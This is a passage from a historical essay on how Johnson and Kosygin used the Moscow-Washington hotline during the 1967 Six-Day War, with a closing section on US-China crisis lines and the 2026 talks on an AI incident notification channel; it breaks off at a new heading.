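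Kosygin wrote that all the great powers had a duty to end the fighting between Israel and Egypt immediately. He said that his government was working for this and hoped that the Americans would do the same and use their influence on Israel. Johnson needed a little time to reach the Situation Room, so at 8:15 the White House sent a telegram that Rusk had already sent to Gromyko through the embassy in Moscow. Rusk wrote that the Americans were "astonished and dismayed" by the fighting, that Israel had assured them it would not start a war while diplomacy continued, and that they wanted the Security Council to stop the fighting. At 8:57 Johnson sent his own reply, in which he welcomed Kosygin's message, promised to use all his influence to end the hostilities, and asked for Soviet support at the United Nations.

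Johnson's reply arrived 72 minutes after Kosygin's first transmission. Johnson worked from a rough translation because the official one was not ready until 10:08. The ordinary route was much slower. Rusk's telegram had left at 5:25 a.m., and Washington did not learn from the embassy until 9:34 that Gromyko had received it.

The operators caused a small misunderstanding. The American operators had asked their Soviet counterparts how to address Kosygin and were told "Comrade Kosygin", so one of the first messages addressed him that way. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington, was at the Moscow end of the line. He later told Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, that the Russians had wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them. Dobrynin guessed what had happened because he knew the Americans well.

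Neither leader could easily check what the other said that morning, including Johnson's claim that Israel had surprised him and Kosygin's that he wanted peace. Still, each learned that the other was not announcing an intervention, and neither blamed the other for the war. Moscow was much harsher in public. In a statement that evening, the Soviet government demanded that the United Nations condemn Israel and hinted that it might act on its own.

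### Was Kosygin's message written before the war?

Historians disagree about what the Soviet Union wanted in June 1967. Traditionalists believe it worked for peace throughout the crisis, while revisionists believe it planned a confrontation and meant to give the Arab states limited military help. Simon and Simon think Kosygin's first message fits the revisionist view better. They argue that Soviet officials drafted it before the fighting began and that Kosygin used it to gain time for the Arab armies.

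The revisionists have some good evidence for the early draft. Before the war Kosygin had gone to see the hotline machine, asked how it worked, and said that it might soon be needed. Soviet intelligence had detailed information about when the war would start. Moscow often prepared documents in advance, and on 5 June Soviet media broadcast reports written before the first shots. Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez, the leading revisionists, found a similar case in a Soviet protest note to Israel from the same day. Its covering letter provided for delivery through Finland after Moscow had broken off relations with Israel, but Moscow delivered the note directly and did not break off relations until five days later.

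Simon and Simon also find the wording of Kosygin's message suspicious. He wrote without urgency and proposed no concrete step, and his message could have waited a few hours. He mentioned fighting only between Israel and Egypt, although Jordan and Syria had been in the war for hours.

Their argument about timing is weaker. They point out that Kosygin ignored Rusk's telegram to Gromyko, and say that the Politburo would not have had time to answer it. They calculate that the telegram reached the American embassy at 1:25 p.m. Moscow time, and that Kosygin left the Politburo for the hotline room at 2 p.m. But they put Moscow eight hours ahead of Washington instead of seven, so the telegram probably arrived about an hour earlier. The embassy still had to deliver it, so time would have been short, but a reply was possible.

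Simon and Simon concede in a note that Moscow may have left out Jordan and Syria innocently, because it did not know they were fighting or had trouble keeping up with the war. Rusk's telegram supports this explanation. Nobody supposes that he wrote it before the fighting began, yet it too mentioned only Israeli and Egyptian forces. The White House sent his text over the hotline unchanged at 8:15, hours after King Hussein had told the American embassy that Jordan was at war.

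Soviet officials quite likely had something ready, since they expected a war and preparing a message for it would have been sensible whatever they wanted. It is much less likely that they were using the message to gain time. By mid-morning the Soviet embassy in Cairo knew that Israel had destroyed the Egyptian air force. The immediate cease-fire that Kosygin asked for had become the best result Egypt could hope for, and every hour of delay helped Israel.

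### A cease-fire settled in New York

Kosygin's next message was late. Simon and Simon believe that the Politburo agreed on its contents at a session that ended at 3 a.m. in Moscow on 6 June, or 8 p.m. on the 5th in Washington. Kosygin sent it at 5:34 a.m. Washington time, almost ten hours later. Vasili Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, met the American chargé d'affaires in Moscow around midday, shortly before the message went out, and spoke as if Kosygin had sent it the night before. Simon and Simon can only suggest that the Soviet machinery was slow and inflexible, that Moscow and its diplomats in New York had misunderstood each other, or that Moscow did not want to give the Americans a negotiating advantage overnight.

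While the message waited, Fedorenko and the American ambassador to the United Nations, Arthur Goldberg, reached a deadlock in New York. Both could accept a cease-fire followed by withdrawal to the armistice lines, which had separated Israel from its neighbours before the war. But Goldberg's draft also required governments to refrain from "acts of force regardless of their nature". The Soviets read this as an attempt to end the Egyptian blockade of the Straits of Tiran. At about 10 p.m. on 5 June, Fedorenko asked for a break to consult his government, but it was 5 a.m. in Moscow and the Politburo had gone home.

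In the delayed message, Kosygin asked Johnson to support an immediate cease-fire and withdrawal, and urged that the Security Council decide that day. It reached Johnson at 5:50 a.m. His advisers met for more than two hours, and he did not approve a reply until 10:03. In it, he explained at length that the United States had been committed to free passage through the straits since 1957, and quoted the main paragraph of Goldberg's draft. The reply reached Moscow at 10:43. Fedorenko and Goldberg had been meeting since 10:00, so Fedorenko first heard from Goldberg what Johnson had written to Kosygin.

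Fedorenko then had to go back to Moscow for instructions. Nathaniel Davis of the White House staff reported early that afternoon that the Russians suffered "a genuine disadvantage" from slower and more distant communications. He wrote that they were trying to adjust to the fighting but had not kept pace with their allies' defeats, and that the delay helped Israel. At 4 p.m. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, told the president that if the Israelis moved fast enough and the Soviets grew worried enough, a simple cease-fire might be the best answer, because the United States could use the new positions on the ground to negotiate a lasting peace.

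Moscow eventually gave up some of its usual caution to save time, and a deputy foreign minister telephoned the Soviet mission in New York on an open line to say that new instructions were coming. Gromyko told Fedorenko to accept the American formula of cease-fire and withdrawal or, if that was no longer possible, a cease-fire alone, even if the Arab states objected. The ambassadors agreed on a cease-fire "as a first step", with no mention of withdrawal, and confirmed it soon after 5:15 p.m.

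At 6:07 p.m. Kosygin told Johnson that he had considered the president's proposals and issued the necessary instructions. Simon and Simon think this only told Johnson what he already knew, and wonder whether Kosygin sent it to stress how much the agreement mattered to him. But Kosygin also wrote that he expected a resolution "with the withdrawal of troops behind the armistice line", while Fedorenko had accepted a simple cease-fire. Thompson, who was in the Situation Room, took the difference seriously, recalling that Fedorenko had agreed to a text that Kosygin "now wanted to get away from". The Americans were surprised and elated. They discussed whether to keep to Johnson's offer of that morning, which included withdrawal, and decided to take what Fedorenko had given them. The Security Council adopted the simple cease-fire unanimously, and Johnson informed Kosygin at 8:23 p.m.

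Thompson thought the Americans would probably have accepted withdrawal if Moscow had insisted on it. So the Soviet Union may have missed out on a resolution it wanted because of poor communication between Moscow and New York. Fedorenko does not seem to have disobeyed his instructions, which allowed a simple cease-fire. Most likely, Kosygin was still writing about the first choice in those instructions after Fedorenko had settled for the second.

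Simon and Simon conclude that Johnson's morning message came too late to affect the Soviet position. It may have had a small effect, since Moscow's new instructions accepted the formula he had quoted, and the call to New York came at about the time his message arrived. But Israel's advance gave Moscow a stronger reason to change its position, and the ambassadors did the bargaining. The two leaders each took hours to agree a text with their advisers, so they could not have negotiated the wording of a resolution by teletype in one day.

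The resolution did not stop the war. On 7 June Kosygin complained that Israel was ignoring it, and Johnson replied that Israel had offered to accept a cease-fire but most of the Arab states had not yet answered. The two leaders were now largely repeating what their ambassadors were saying in New York.

### "You know where our carriers are"

Johnson had also used his message of 6 June to deal with a dangerous rumour. On the first day of the war, King Hussein told foreign ambassadors that Jordanian radar had picked up sixteen aircraft arriving at an Israeli airfield from carriers off the coast. The Americans answered that their carriers were at least 400 miles from Israel and that the radar had probably detected returning Israeli bombers. By the next morning, Cairo radio was reporting that American aircraft had taken part in the attacks. Crowds attacked American embassies, and Egypt broke off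 relations with Washington that evening. Soviet newspapers and radio also accused the United States of taking part in the aggression.

Johnson told Kosygin that he was puzzled by the Soviet press and that the Egyptian charge was "wholly false". He added: "Since you know where our carriers are, I hope you can put Cairo right". Soviet ships had in fact followed the American carriers constantly since 2 June, according to a naval report cited in the notes to the State Department's *175. Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*. Photographs on NavSource, from the archives of *Life* magazine, show Soviet warships among the vessels escorting the carrier *America* that month.

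American diplomats had already complained in Moscow about the Soviet press, but Kuznetsov told them only that not everything in the newspaper *Izvestia* was official policy. Johnson's complaint had more effect. According to Simon and Simon, the Soviet government asked its ships in the Mediterranean whether American aircraft had joined the fighting against Egypt. The ships reported that the aircraft had not, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet media.

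The denial worked because Kosygin could check it. Soviet captains could see where the carriers were, so the carriers' position was not private information in Fearon's sense. Kosygin had also never believed the Egyptian charge, so Johnson did not have to change his mind about much. Johnson mainly gave Kosygin a reason to check the charge and stop repeating it.

Kosygin did not tell Johnson what Soviet ships had reported. The Americans therefore kept denying the charge in Moscow and at the United Nations, and Johnson raised it again on 7 June, complaining that seven Arab countries had broken off relations because of it. Simon and Simon suggest that Kosygin's silence preserved a small bargaining advantage. There is also no sign that he told Cairo the charge was false, as Johnson had asked. On 8 June Israeli radio was reportedly broadcasting what it said was a recording of Hussein and the Egyptian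 president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, agreeing on the story by radio-telephone. If the recording was genuine, Nasser already knew the charge was false.

### The attack on the USS *Liberty*

Two days after Cairo accused American pilots of bombing Egypt, the US Navy sent armed aircraft towards the Egyptian coast to help the USS *Liberty*. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Arab-Israeli “Six-Day War” and the Attack on USS Liberty (AGTR-5)* describes the *Liberty* as an intelligence ship in international waters. The naval signals and hotline messages in the second part of Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, which covers 8 to 10 June, show how Johnson's explanation to Kosygin compared with the pilots' orders.

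The American high command had ordered the *Liberty* to stay 100 miles from the coasts of the countries at war, but the orders never reached the ship. At about 8:05 a.m. Washington time on 8 June, Israeli jets began strafing it, making about six runs. Torpedo boats followed, and one torpedo hit the starboard side. The ship listed but stayed afloat, although Simon and Simon write that it sank.

The commander of the Sixth Fleet, the American fleet in the Mediterranean, did not know who the attackers were. He declared them hostile and told the carriers *America* and *Saratoga* to send eight attack aircraft with fighter cover. At 9:39 he authorized the pilots to use force, "including destruction as necessary", to protect the *Liberty*. He forbade them to pursue anyone towards land and told them to avoid the waters between the *Liberty* and the shore except to defend the ship.

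Moscow could easily have misread this flight. Crews on the Soviet ships following the carriers could see aircraft taking off towards Egypt, but could not know the pilots' orders. Egypt was just as likely to think the Americans were joining the war, and the United States no longer had diplomatic relations with Egypt.

At 10:15 a.m. Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, telephoned the Soviet chargé d'affaires in Washington, Yuri Chernyakov. Kohler told him that an American ship had been torpedoed and that eight aircraft were on their way only to investigate. Israel was by then admitting its mistake and sending what the American attaché in Tel Aviv called "abject apologies". The fleet recalled its aircraft at 10:40, probably before any of them had reached the *Liberty*, and the attaché's report reached the Pentagon five minutes later. Kohler called Chernyakov again at 11 to say that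 the attackers had been Israeli.

Johnson's hotline message left at 11:17 and arrived at 11:24. He wrote that Israeli forces had apparently torpedoed the *Liberty*, "an auxiliary ship", in error, and that aircraft from the *Saratoga* were going to investigate. He said investigation was "the sole purpose of this flight" and asked Kosygin to see that the "proper parties" knew. This was the only exchange Johnson began. He sent the message before answering Kosygin's about Israeli withdrawal, which had arrived an hour earlier.

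Kosygin replied at 12:20 that he had immediately passed the message on to Nasser. He called the vessel a "Liberty type ship", apparently mistaking its name for a class of ship, and Kohler corrected this by telephone. Johnson thanked Kosygin that afternoon and told him that ten men had died, by the count at that time.

Chernyakov had heard the news more than an hour before Johnson's message arrived, but according to Simon and Simon, Kosygin first learned of the attack from the hotline. This is the week's clearest evidence that the hotline was faster than an embassy for urgent news. The other channels still helped. Washington gave the Soviets the same explanation through Chernyakov, the hotline and the American embassy in Moscow, and Simon and Simon report that these efforts impressed the Soviet leadership. In July 1914, by contrast, Wilhelm and his ambassador had given the Russians conflicting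 messages.

Johnson's explanation was not quite accurate. The aircraft came from two carriers, not one, and had been under orders to fight if necessary. The fleet had already called them back when he sent the message. He also left out the *Liberty*'s intelligence mission. Kohler's first call had been riskier, because he promised that the aircraft were only going to investigate while they had permission to destroy attackers whom nobody in Washington had identified. If those attackers had been Egyptian, the pilots might have attacked them within the hour, contradicting his assurance.

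Kosygin could still believe the main point, that the United States was not attacking Egypt. Soviet ships could follow the carriers and watch whether the aircraft turned back, and Egypt would know very soon if they crossed its coast. A lie would have gained Johnson an hour at most and left Moscow with no reason to believe his next message. Israel's admission also supported his account because it explained the flight without relying on American honesty. The American and Soviet governments both wanted to avoid fighting each other by accident. In 1961 the CIA's analysts had expected a warning about a stray missile to be believable for much the same reason.

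Rostow told Johnson that day that the link existed partly to prevent military moves from being misread in this way. Thompson later called the message a very successful use of the hotline and said it had made a big impression on the Russians. Nobody can know what Moscow would have done without the message, since the aircraft turned round so early. Rusk thought Israel's prompt admission might itself have prevented very serious consequences. He was probably right, because the admission removed the danger that American pilots would fire on the wrong country's forces.

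Johnson and Kosygin cooperated over the *Liberty* but not over the war. In his message that morning, Kosygin had insisted that Israel withdraw from the territory it had taken. Johnson answered at 12:01 p.m. that he doubted the United States alone could make both sides cease fire. Neither leader used the line on 9 June. Kosygin's next message, on the morning of 10 June, threatened military action.

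## The Soviet threat of 10 June 1967 and the American reply

Israel attacked Syria by land on 9 June. Its troops fought their way up the Golan Heights, from which Syrian guns had been shelling Israeli villages. Damascus lay beyond the Heights. Simon and Simon call Syria the Soviet Union's most precious ally, and Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, noticed that the Soviets were far more sensitive about Syria's troubles than about Egypt's. Israel and Syria both accepted the Security Council's call for a cease-fire but kept fighting.

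Socialist states meeting in Moscow then announced that they would do "everything necessary" to help the Arabs if Israel did not stop and withdraw. In American telegrams collected by Jewish Virtual Library, the Israeli diplomat Gideon Rafael said the Soviets seemed to be putting statements on record before taking some unspecified action.

Rusk was already pressing Israel with an urgent message sent through the American ambassador there, Walworth Barbour. The answer reached Washington at about 3 a.m. on 10 June. The Israeli foreign minister, Abba Eban, hoped for a real cease-fire within a few hours and said that Israel did not intend to go on to Damascus. He said the cease-fire kept failing because nobody on the ground could verify who was firing and because the Syrians started shelling again each time the Israelis stopped. Moscow broke off diplomatic relations with Israel at about 6:45. At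 7:45 Barbour reported that the Israelis believed the firing had ended.

### Six messages in just over three hours

The State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* gives the times of the exchange that followed, in Washington time.

| Sender | Sent | Johnson saw or approved it | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosygin | 8:48 a.m. | 9:05 a.m. | Threat of independent action |
| Johnson | 9:39 a.m. | 9:30 a.m. | Israel's assurances; hope that Moscow is pressing Syria |
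| Kosygin | 9:44 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. | Israel is still advancing |
| Johnson | 10:58 a.m. | 10:50 a.m. | Israel regards the cease-fire as in effect |
| Kosygin | 11:31 a.m. | 11:43 a.m. | Moscow has contacted Damascus |
| Johnson | 11:58 a.m. | 11:54 a.m. | The fighting appears to be ending |

Kosygin wrote that Israel had completely ignored the Security Council. If the fighting did not stop "in the next few hours", the Soviet Union would have to take an "independent decision", which might lead to a clash with the United States and a "grave catastrophe". He proposed that Johnson demand an unconditional halt from Israel. He said Moscow would warn Israel that the Soviet Union would otherwise take the necessary actions, "including military". He ended by asking for Johnson's views.

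Johnson had joined his advisers in the Situation Room at 8:57. Thompson checked the Russian text to make sure it included the word "military". His recollections, in the State Department's *245. Memorandum of Conversation*, describe a discussion of whether Moscow wanted to send forces or was testing the Americans. Some feared that too polite an answer would look like backing down. Thompson wondered whether the Soviets suspected Washington of wanting to bring down the Syrian government.

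Johnson sent a calm answer that did not mention the threat. He told Kosygin what Rusk had asked of Israel, what Israel had promised, and what Barbour had reported at 7:45. He added that the United States had no means of reaching the Syrian government and hoped that Moscow had been making similar appeals there. This gave Kosygin a useful alternative to carrying out his threat and made him partly responsible for the cease-fire.

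Kosygin sent his answer five minutes later. Johnson's text took more than two of those minutes to print, so Kosygin was probably standing near the machine and replying to a rough spoken translation. On 6 June, by contrast, each leader had taken hours to agree a text with his colleagues. Kosygin now wrote that Israel was attacking towards Damascus with aircraft, artillery and tanks, and that Moscow was in constant contact with the Syrians. He urged Johnson to act quickly but did not repeat the threat.

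Each leader was relying on an ally's account of the battle. Johnson's advisers suspected Kosygin was right that the Israelis were still advancing. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, tried to check this through friendly countries that still had diplomats in Damascus. The most useful news came from the television broadcast of the Security Council's meeting, which showed that Israel had told General Odd Bull, the head of the UN observers, that it would accept any cease-fire arrangements he suggested and considered the cease-fire to be in effect.

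Bundy put this into Johnson's second reply. Johnson also passed on Israel's categorical assurance that it was not advancing on Damascus. He asked Kosygin to confirm that he had used his influence with the Syrians, and to say publicly that Nasser's charge of American participation in the war was false.

Kosygin ignored the request about Nasser. He wrote that Moscow had just contacted Damascus on his instructions, and that the Syrians reported fighting near Quneitra, a town on the Golan Heights. He claimed to have done everything possible to stop the war but did not say that he had asked Syria to stop firing, so it is unclear whether this was a helpful response to Johnson's appeal, as Simon and Simon consider it. However, he no longer mentioned an offensive towards Damascus and had moved on to the next step he wanted, an Israeli withdrawal. Johnson replied that the fighting seemed to be ending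 and that he hoped for lasting peace.

### Pressure on Israel

Nicholas Katzenbach, the under secretary of state, left the Situation Room early to see the Israeli ambassador, Avraham Harman, at 10 a.m. He told Harman that the shooting had to stop immediately. The United States had told Moscow that Israel said the fighting was over, and Katzenbach warned that this "had better be" correct or American credibility with the Russians would suffer. Harman replied that Israel was not invading Syria and was only occupying high ground to prevent more shelling.

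Johnson's first reply to Kosygin had been careful on this point, reporting only what the Israelis had told Barbour they believed. Even so, some of his credibility with Moscow depended on what an ally would do, as Wilhelm's had in 1914 after he promised to influence Vienna.

Washington had other reasons besides the Soviet threat to press Israel. Katzenbach told Harman that Congress had lost patience with the failure to stop the fighting. At 9:58 a telegram arrived from Morocco, a friendly Arab country. In it, the foreign minister warned that American inaction would hand the Arab world to the Soviets "on a silver platter".

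### The order to the Sixth Fleet

Johnson also moved warships without telling Kosygin. In October 1968, sixteen months later, Saunders recorded Helms's account of the decision in *244. Memorandum for the Record*. While Johnson was out of the room, McNamara asked whether to turn the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean. Thompson and Helms agreed, and Helms pointed out that the Soviet submarines watching the fleet would immediately report the turn to Moscow. When Johnson came back and heard the idea, he told them to "go ahead", and McNamara telephoned the order over a secure line.

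The written order confirms that the fleet moved, but more cautiously than Helms's story suggests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the order at 11:22 a.m. and called the movements "precautionary only", though they wanted the necessary preparations made. The two carrier groups were to steam at moderate speed towards a point south of Cyprus, more than 100 miles off the coast where Israel meets Lebanon. They could not go further east or south without new orders. A squadron of amphibious ships would wait off southern Crete. Nobody was to tell the press why the ships were moving.

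The recollections differ in places. Thompson's account, recorded in November 1968, does not mention the fleet, although Helms remembered him as one of the first to support moving it. Robarge (2005) writes in *CIA Analysis of the 1967 Arab-Israeli War* that everyone present endorsed the move and that Helms made his point about the submarines to Johnson himself.

*Reader's Digest* published another version, based on interviews with participants. According to the summary in JTA's *‘reader’s Digest’ Reports Kosygin Hot Line Pressure on Lbj During Six-day War* (1968), the magazine reported that Johnson sent ships towards the Syrian coast after Kosygin's third message that day. In fact, the order went out nine minutes before that message left Moscow. The magazine also said Johnson told Kosygin that he could control the Israelis no better than the Russians could control the Arabs, but Johnson wrote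 nothing like this in his three messages.

Robarge writes that Moscow "got the message" from the fleet and that a cease-fire followed. The recorded times give little support to this account. Nobody recorded when McNamara telephoned, and it may have been well before 11:22. But Kosygin had stopped repeating his threat by 9:44, and a submarine is unlikely to have seen the carriers turn and reported it to Moscow by then. His third message, the mildest, came so soon after the written order that the ships had barely had time to respond.

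Johnson's messages and the fleet's movements complemented each other. His replies gave Kosygin facts he could use and ignored the threat, so Kosygin could drop it without retracting anything. Turning the fleet addressed the worry that such polite replies would look weak. Soviet submarines would detect the turn, so Johnson did not have to write a threat of his own. Because the Americans kept the reason for the turn out of the newspapers, Kosygin would not have to answer a public challenge.

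The move was a costly signal in Fearon's terms, since carriers closer to the war could more easily end up in it. But the added risk was small, so a president who had no intention of fighting could also have sent ships at moderate speed to a point far offshore.

The move could also have backfired. On 6 June Johnson had used the carriers' distance from Israel to show that the United States was not in the war, and now they were moving closer. If the Soviets suspected an American plan against the Syrian government, the approaching ships would have strengthened that suspicion. Johnson's messages about restraining Israel made this interpretation less likely.

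### What Moscow intended

Revisionist historians such as Ginor and Remez think the danger was real and that Moscow revived plans to intervene when Israel invaded Syria. Soviet diplomats gave similar warnings elsewhere. At the United Nations, Arkady Shevchenko told the American diplomat Richard Pedersen that continued fighting could lead to military measures and to a confrontation neither power wanted. Later in the meeting he said that Moscow would have to respond if Israel took Damascus. The Americans had the impression that he meant some sort of military aid to Syria, which need not have involved Soviet troops.

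Kosygin may instead have been bluffing to save Syria. In May the CIA had judged that Moscow probably could not help the Arabs openly and would not, for fear of a confrontation with the United States. Robarge recounts that Rusk told Helms, "if this is a mistake, it's a beaut". Another CIA memorandum, which Johnson saw at about the time of the exchange, still referred to a standard Soviet desire to avoid direct confrontation. A threat was also one of the few ways Moscow could help Syria within hours. Kosygin never said what the military action would be, so he remained free to do very little.

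Simon and Simon attribute the harder tone to intense arguments within the Soviet leadership about how to defend Syria. This explanation fits the evidence best. A divided Politburo might well have agreed on a vague threat that ended with a request for Johnson's views, and its members would have wanted to know how the Americans would react to an intervention, which the KGB was trying to find out the same day. But the explanation is hard to test, because the Politburo's records give its decisions without the details of its discussions.

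Simon and Simon do not decide whether the Soviet threat was real or a bluff. They call the message reckless either way, because an ultimatum from one nuclear power to another made a clash more likely. Johnson could not tell whether the Soviets were bluffing either, but his reply made sense in both cases because it conceded nothing beyond what he was already doing and gave them a reason to wait if they were ready to intervene.

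### How much the hotline contributed

The fighting stopped without Soviet intervention, and Simon and Simon give most of the credit to the level-headed Americans. Thompson also thought the day showed how important it was for a president to stay calm. Johnson deserves credit for doing so, since some of his advisers worried about looking weak and the Soviet threat invited a counter-threat.

Israel's position probably mattered more. About six hours before Kosygin's first message, Eban had said that Israel hoped to stop within hours. By the end of 10 June it held the Golan Heights. If the Israeli government had wanted Damascus too, Johnson's assurances would soon have proved false, and Kosygin would have had to act on his threat or abandon it in public. The Americans believed the Israelis could have reached the city. Thompson recalled that some senior officials wondered afterwards whether the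 United States should have let them do so, although nobody had suggested it in the Situation Room.

Kosygin's threat may have ended the fighting slightly sooner, because Katzenbach went straight from the Situation Room to press Harman. But Rusk had made the same demand during the night, before any threat arrived on the hotline.

The hotline helped both to create the danger and to reduce it. It let Kosygin send an ultimatum with a deadline of a few hours, which would have made little sense through the embassies because they had taken up to four hours to deliver Rusk's telegram to Gromyko on 5 June. It also let Johnson answer in less than an hour and send a correction when better news came from New York. Without it, the two governments might still have avoided a clash, since the fighting was ending anyway, but Moscow would have known less that morning about what Washington was doing to stop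 Israel.

### Sedov's lunch with Garthoff

The Soviets tried to learn more about American intentions through a slower channel. Boris Sedov, a KGB officer at the Soviet embassy in Washington, had instructions to sound out Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official, on the possible consequences of Soviet intervention. Sedov had warned Garthoff on 24 May that the Soviet Union would enter the conflict if the United States did. The two men met for lunch on 10 June, too late to affect the exchange between their leaders.

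Simon and Simon warn that hotline messages can move so fast that leaders decide before they have information from slower sources. If the morning's messages had turned hostile, whatever Sedov learned about American resolve would have reached Moscow too late to calm anyone.

Something similar seems to have happened on the American side. Pedersen's mission telegraphed its report of Shevchenko's remarks at 2:16 p.m., and Washington received it at 3:41. Unless somebody had telephoned the news earlier, Johnson finished the exchange without knowing that a Soviet diplomat had linked a Soviet response to the fall of Damascus. The remark would have been useful to him because it suggested that Moscow might tolerate an Israeli halt on the Golan Heights.

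The hotline was only partly to blame for this. The war was moving quickly however the leaders communicated, and Kosygin could have waited for Sedov's report before making a threat. But when messages arrive within minutes, leaders are tempted to answer just as quickly, as Kosygin did at 9:44.

### Glassboro

Johnson and Kosygin met at Glassboro, New Jersey, from 23 to 25 June, and the hotline came up repeatedly. Johnson praised Kosygin for starting the exchanges and said they had "managed to alleviate the situation". Simon and Simon think this is only partly true, because Kosygin had also used the line to threaten.

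When Johnson suggested an annual summit, Kosygin declined and said Johnson could use the hotline whenever he wanted to talk, not just in a crisis. Simon and Simon find this casual attitude troubling because it made the line less special in an emergency. But the two governments' leaders sent no more messages over the line for four years, until another international crisis began.

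## The US–China crisis lines and the AI incident channel of 2026

The United States and China already have a telephone link between their presidents, announced in 1998, and another between their defence ministries, agreed in 2008. The AI incident channel that they agreed to set up in September 2026 will join these lines. China has often chosen not to use the existing lines, and American officials who call Beijing in a crisis have sometimes waited days for an answer or received none. By comparison, Kosygin answered one of Johnson's messages in five minutes on 10 June 1967.

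### Calls that Beijing did not take

Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, and Tang Jiaxuan, the Chinese foreign minister, announced the presidential link in April 1998. Talks on it had begun after a military confrontation in the Taiwan Strait two years earlier. American officials proposed the defence telephone link in the early 2000s, but China did not agree to it until February 2008. The two governments added video to the defence link in 2015 and set up a separate hotline for cybercrime in 2016.

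Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, compare these agreements with what happened when American officials tried to reach Beijing in a crisis.

| Year | Event | American attempt | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Clinton calls President Jiang Zemin | Jiang refuses the call for several days |
| 2001 | Collision of an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter | The US ambassador calls the foreign ministry | Answer after 12 hours |
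| 2016 | Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | Radio messages to the ship | The crew acknowledges the messages, then ignores them |
| 2020 | Chinese fear of an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley uses the defence link | His counterpart takes the call |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the House, visits Taiwan | The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and Milley try their counterparts | Neither gets through |
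| 2023 | American forces shoot down a Chinese balloon | Austin uses the defence link | Beijing refuses the call |

The balloon case annoyed American officials most, because they had understood that the defence link was meant for exactly this kind of event. The Chinese defence ministry explained that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

The table supports a narrower complaint than that of American officials, who tend to describe this as a channel that does not work. The 2001 collision did not test a hotline, because the ambassador was making an ordinary diplomatic call and the defence link did not yet exist. In 2016 nobody seems to have tried the link. It carried Milley's call in 2020, and in 2023 somebody in Beijing decided not to accept Austin's. The equipment was apparently fine, and better equipment would not have changed that decision.

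The United States has also failed to use a chance to talk. In 1950 Washington received indirect warnings that China would enter the Korean War if American forces crossed the 38th parallel, but it did not ask Beijing whether to take them seriously. China then intervened.

### Why China leaves a call unanswered

Freeman and McFarland's article takes its title from a Chinese objection to crisis lines in general. According to experts the article draws on, Chinese leaders think that a hotline or a code of conduct helps to legitimize American military operations near China, which Beijing wants to stop. On this view, it is like giving a seat belt to a driver who speeds. An American commander may send more aircraft close to the Chinese coast if he knows that a phone call can contain the damage from a collision, while leaving such calls unanswered keeps the flights risky.

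The reasoning is coherent but fits only some of the cases. It fits the 2001 collision best, because that involved an American surveillance flight. It does not explain why Jiang refused to speak to Clinton about the embassy, since no American patrol was involved. There is also little sign that unanswered calls have made the United States more cautious, as its ships and aircraft have kept operating near China.

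Freeman and McFarland give several other reasons. Chinese military writers describe a crisis as an opportunity to show resolve and gain leverage, and a quick reassuring call could waste it. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that Washington and Moscow could talk openly because they were roughly equal in military power, while China is still the weaker side. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says China puts secrecy and the ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance. Chinese officials also think the American interest in crisis lines distracts from the real problem, which they see as Washington's refusal to respect China's political system and core interests.

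Another, more mundane explanation is that information in the Chinese system flows down more easily than up, and junior officials who talk to a foreign government on their own risk accusations of foreign influence. Nobody wants to pick up the telephone until the top leaders have agreed what to say, which can take days. This explains the 12-hour delay in 2001 well, and perhaps part of the delay in 1999. But the need for agreement doesn't always prevent leaders from using a hotline, since Kosygin had to consult the Politburo in 1967 and still began most of the exchanges.

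China seems to answer when it is worried about an imminent American attack, and to stay silent when it is angry or sees something to gain from waiting. The most useful evidence for this is the difference between 2020 and 2023. In 2020 Chinese commanders feared that President Donald Trump might create a military crisis before the election, and they wanted to hear Milley's assurance that Trump would not. In 2023 the United States had already shot down the balloon, and Austin probably had little to tell them that they wanted to hear.

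China negotiates readily once a crisis is over. Freeman and McFarland conclude that China values these talks as a way to repair relations, and they warn Washington not to assume that China will therefore want to communicate quickly in the next crisis. They published their article on 2 January 2026, almost nine months before the agreement on an AI channel.

### From Geneva to New York, 2024 to 2026

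American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement, and they held no second round while Joe Biden was president. However, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

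The subject came up again in 2026 through trade talks. Trump visited Beijing in May, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May announced that he and Xi had agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". They also discussed a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts. The officials who worked on trade that summer, led by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, then also took up AI.

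*Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported on 16 September that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" from AI at talks that weekend. Bessent met He in New York on 20 September and told reporters afterwards that he had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. "We want a shared vision of common goals and common threats," he said (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). Chinese state media mentioned only discussions of issues "relating to AI".

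Accounts differed on how far the two sides had got. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, wrote on 21 September that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal, and that the negotiators had kept export controls on AI chips out of the discussion. But Bessent told CNBC after the meeting that the two sides had already agreed on a formal dialogue that would include an emergency hotline. The Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報 reported the interview in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* ("Bessent says China and the US will hold further AI safety talks in Shenzhen in two months").

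On 24 September a spokesman for China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). He meant the first under the mechanism for trade talks, as the two sides had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024.

### Two versions of the agreement

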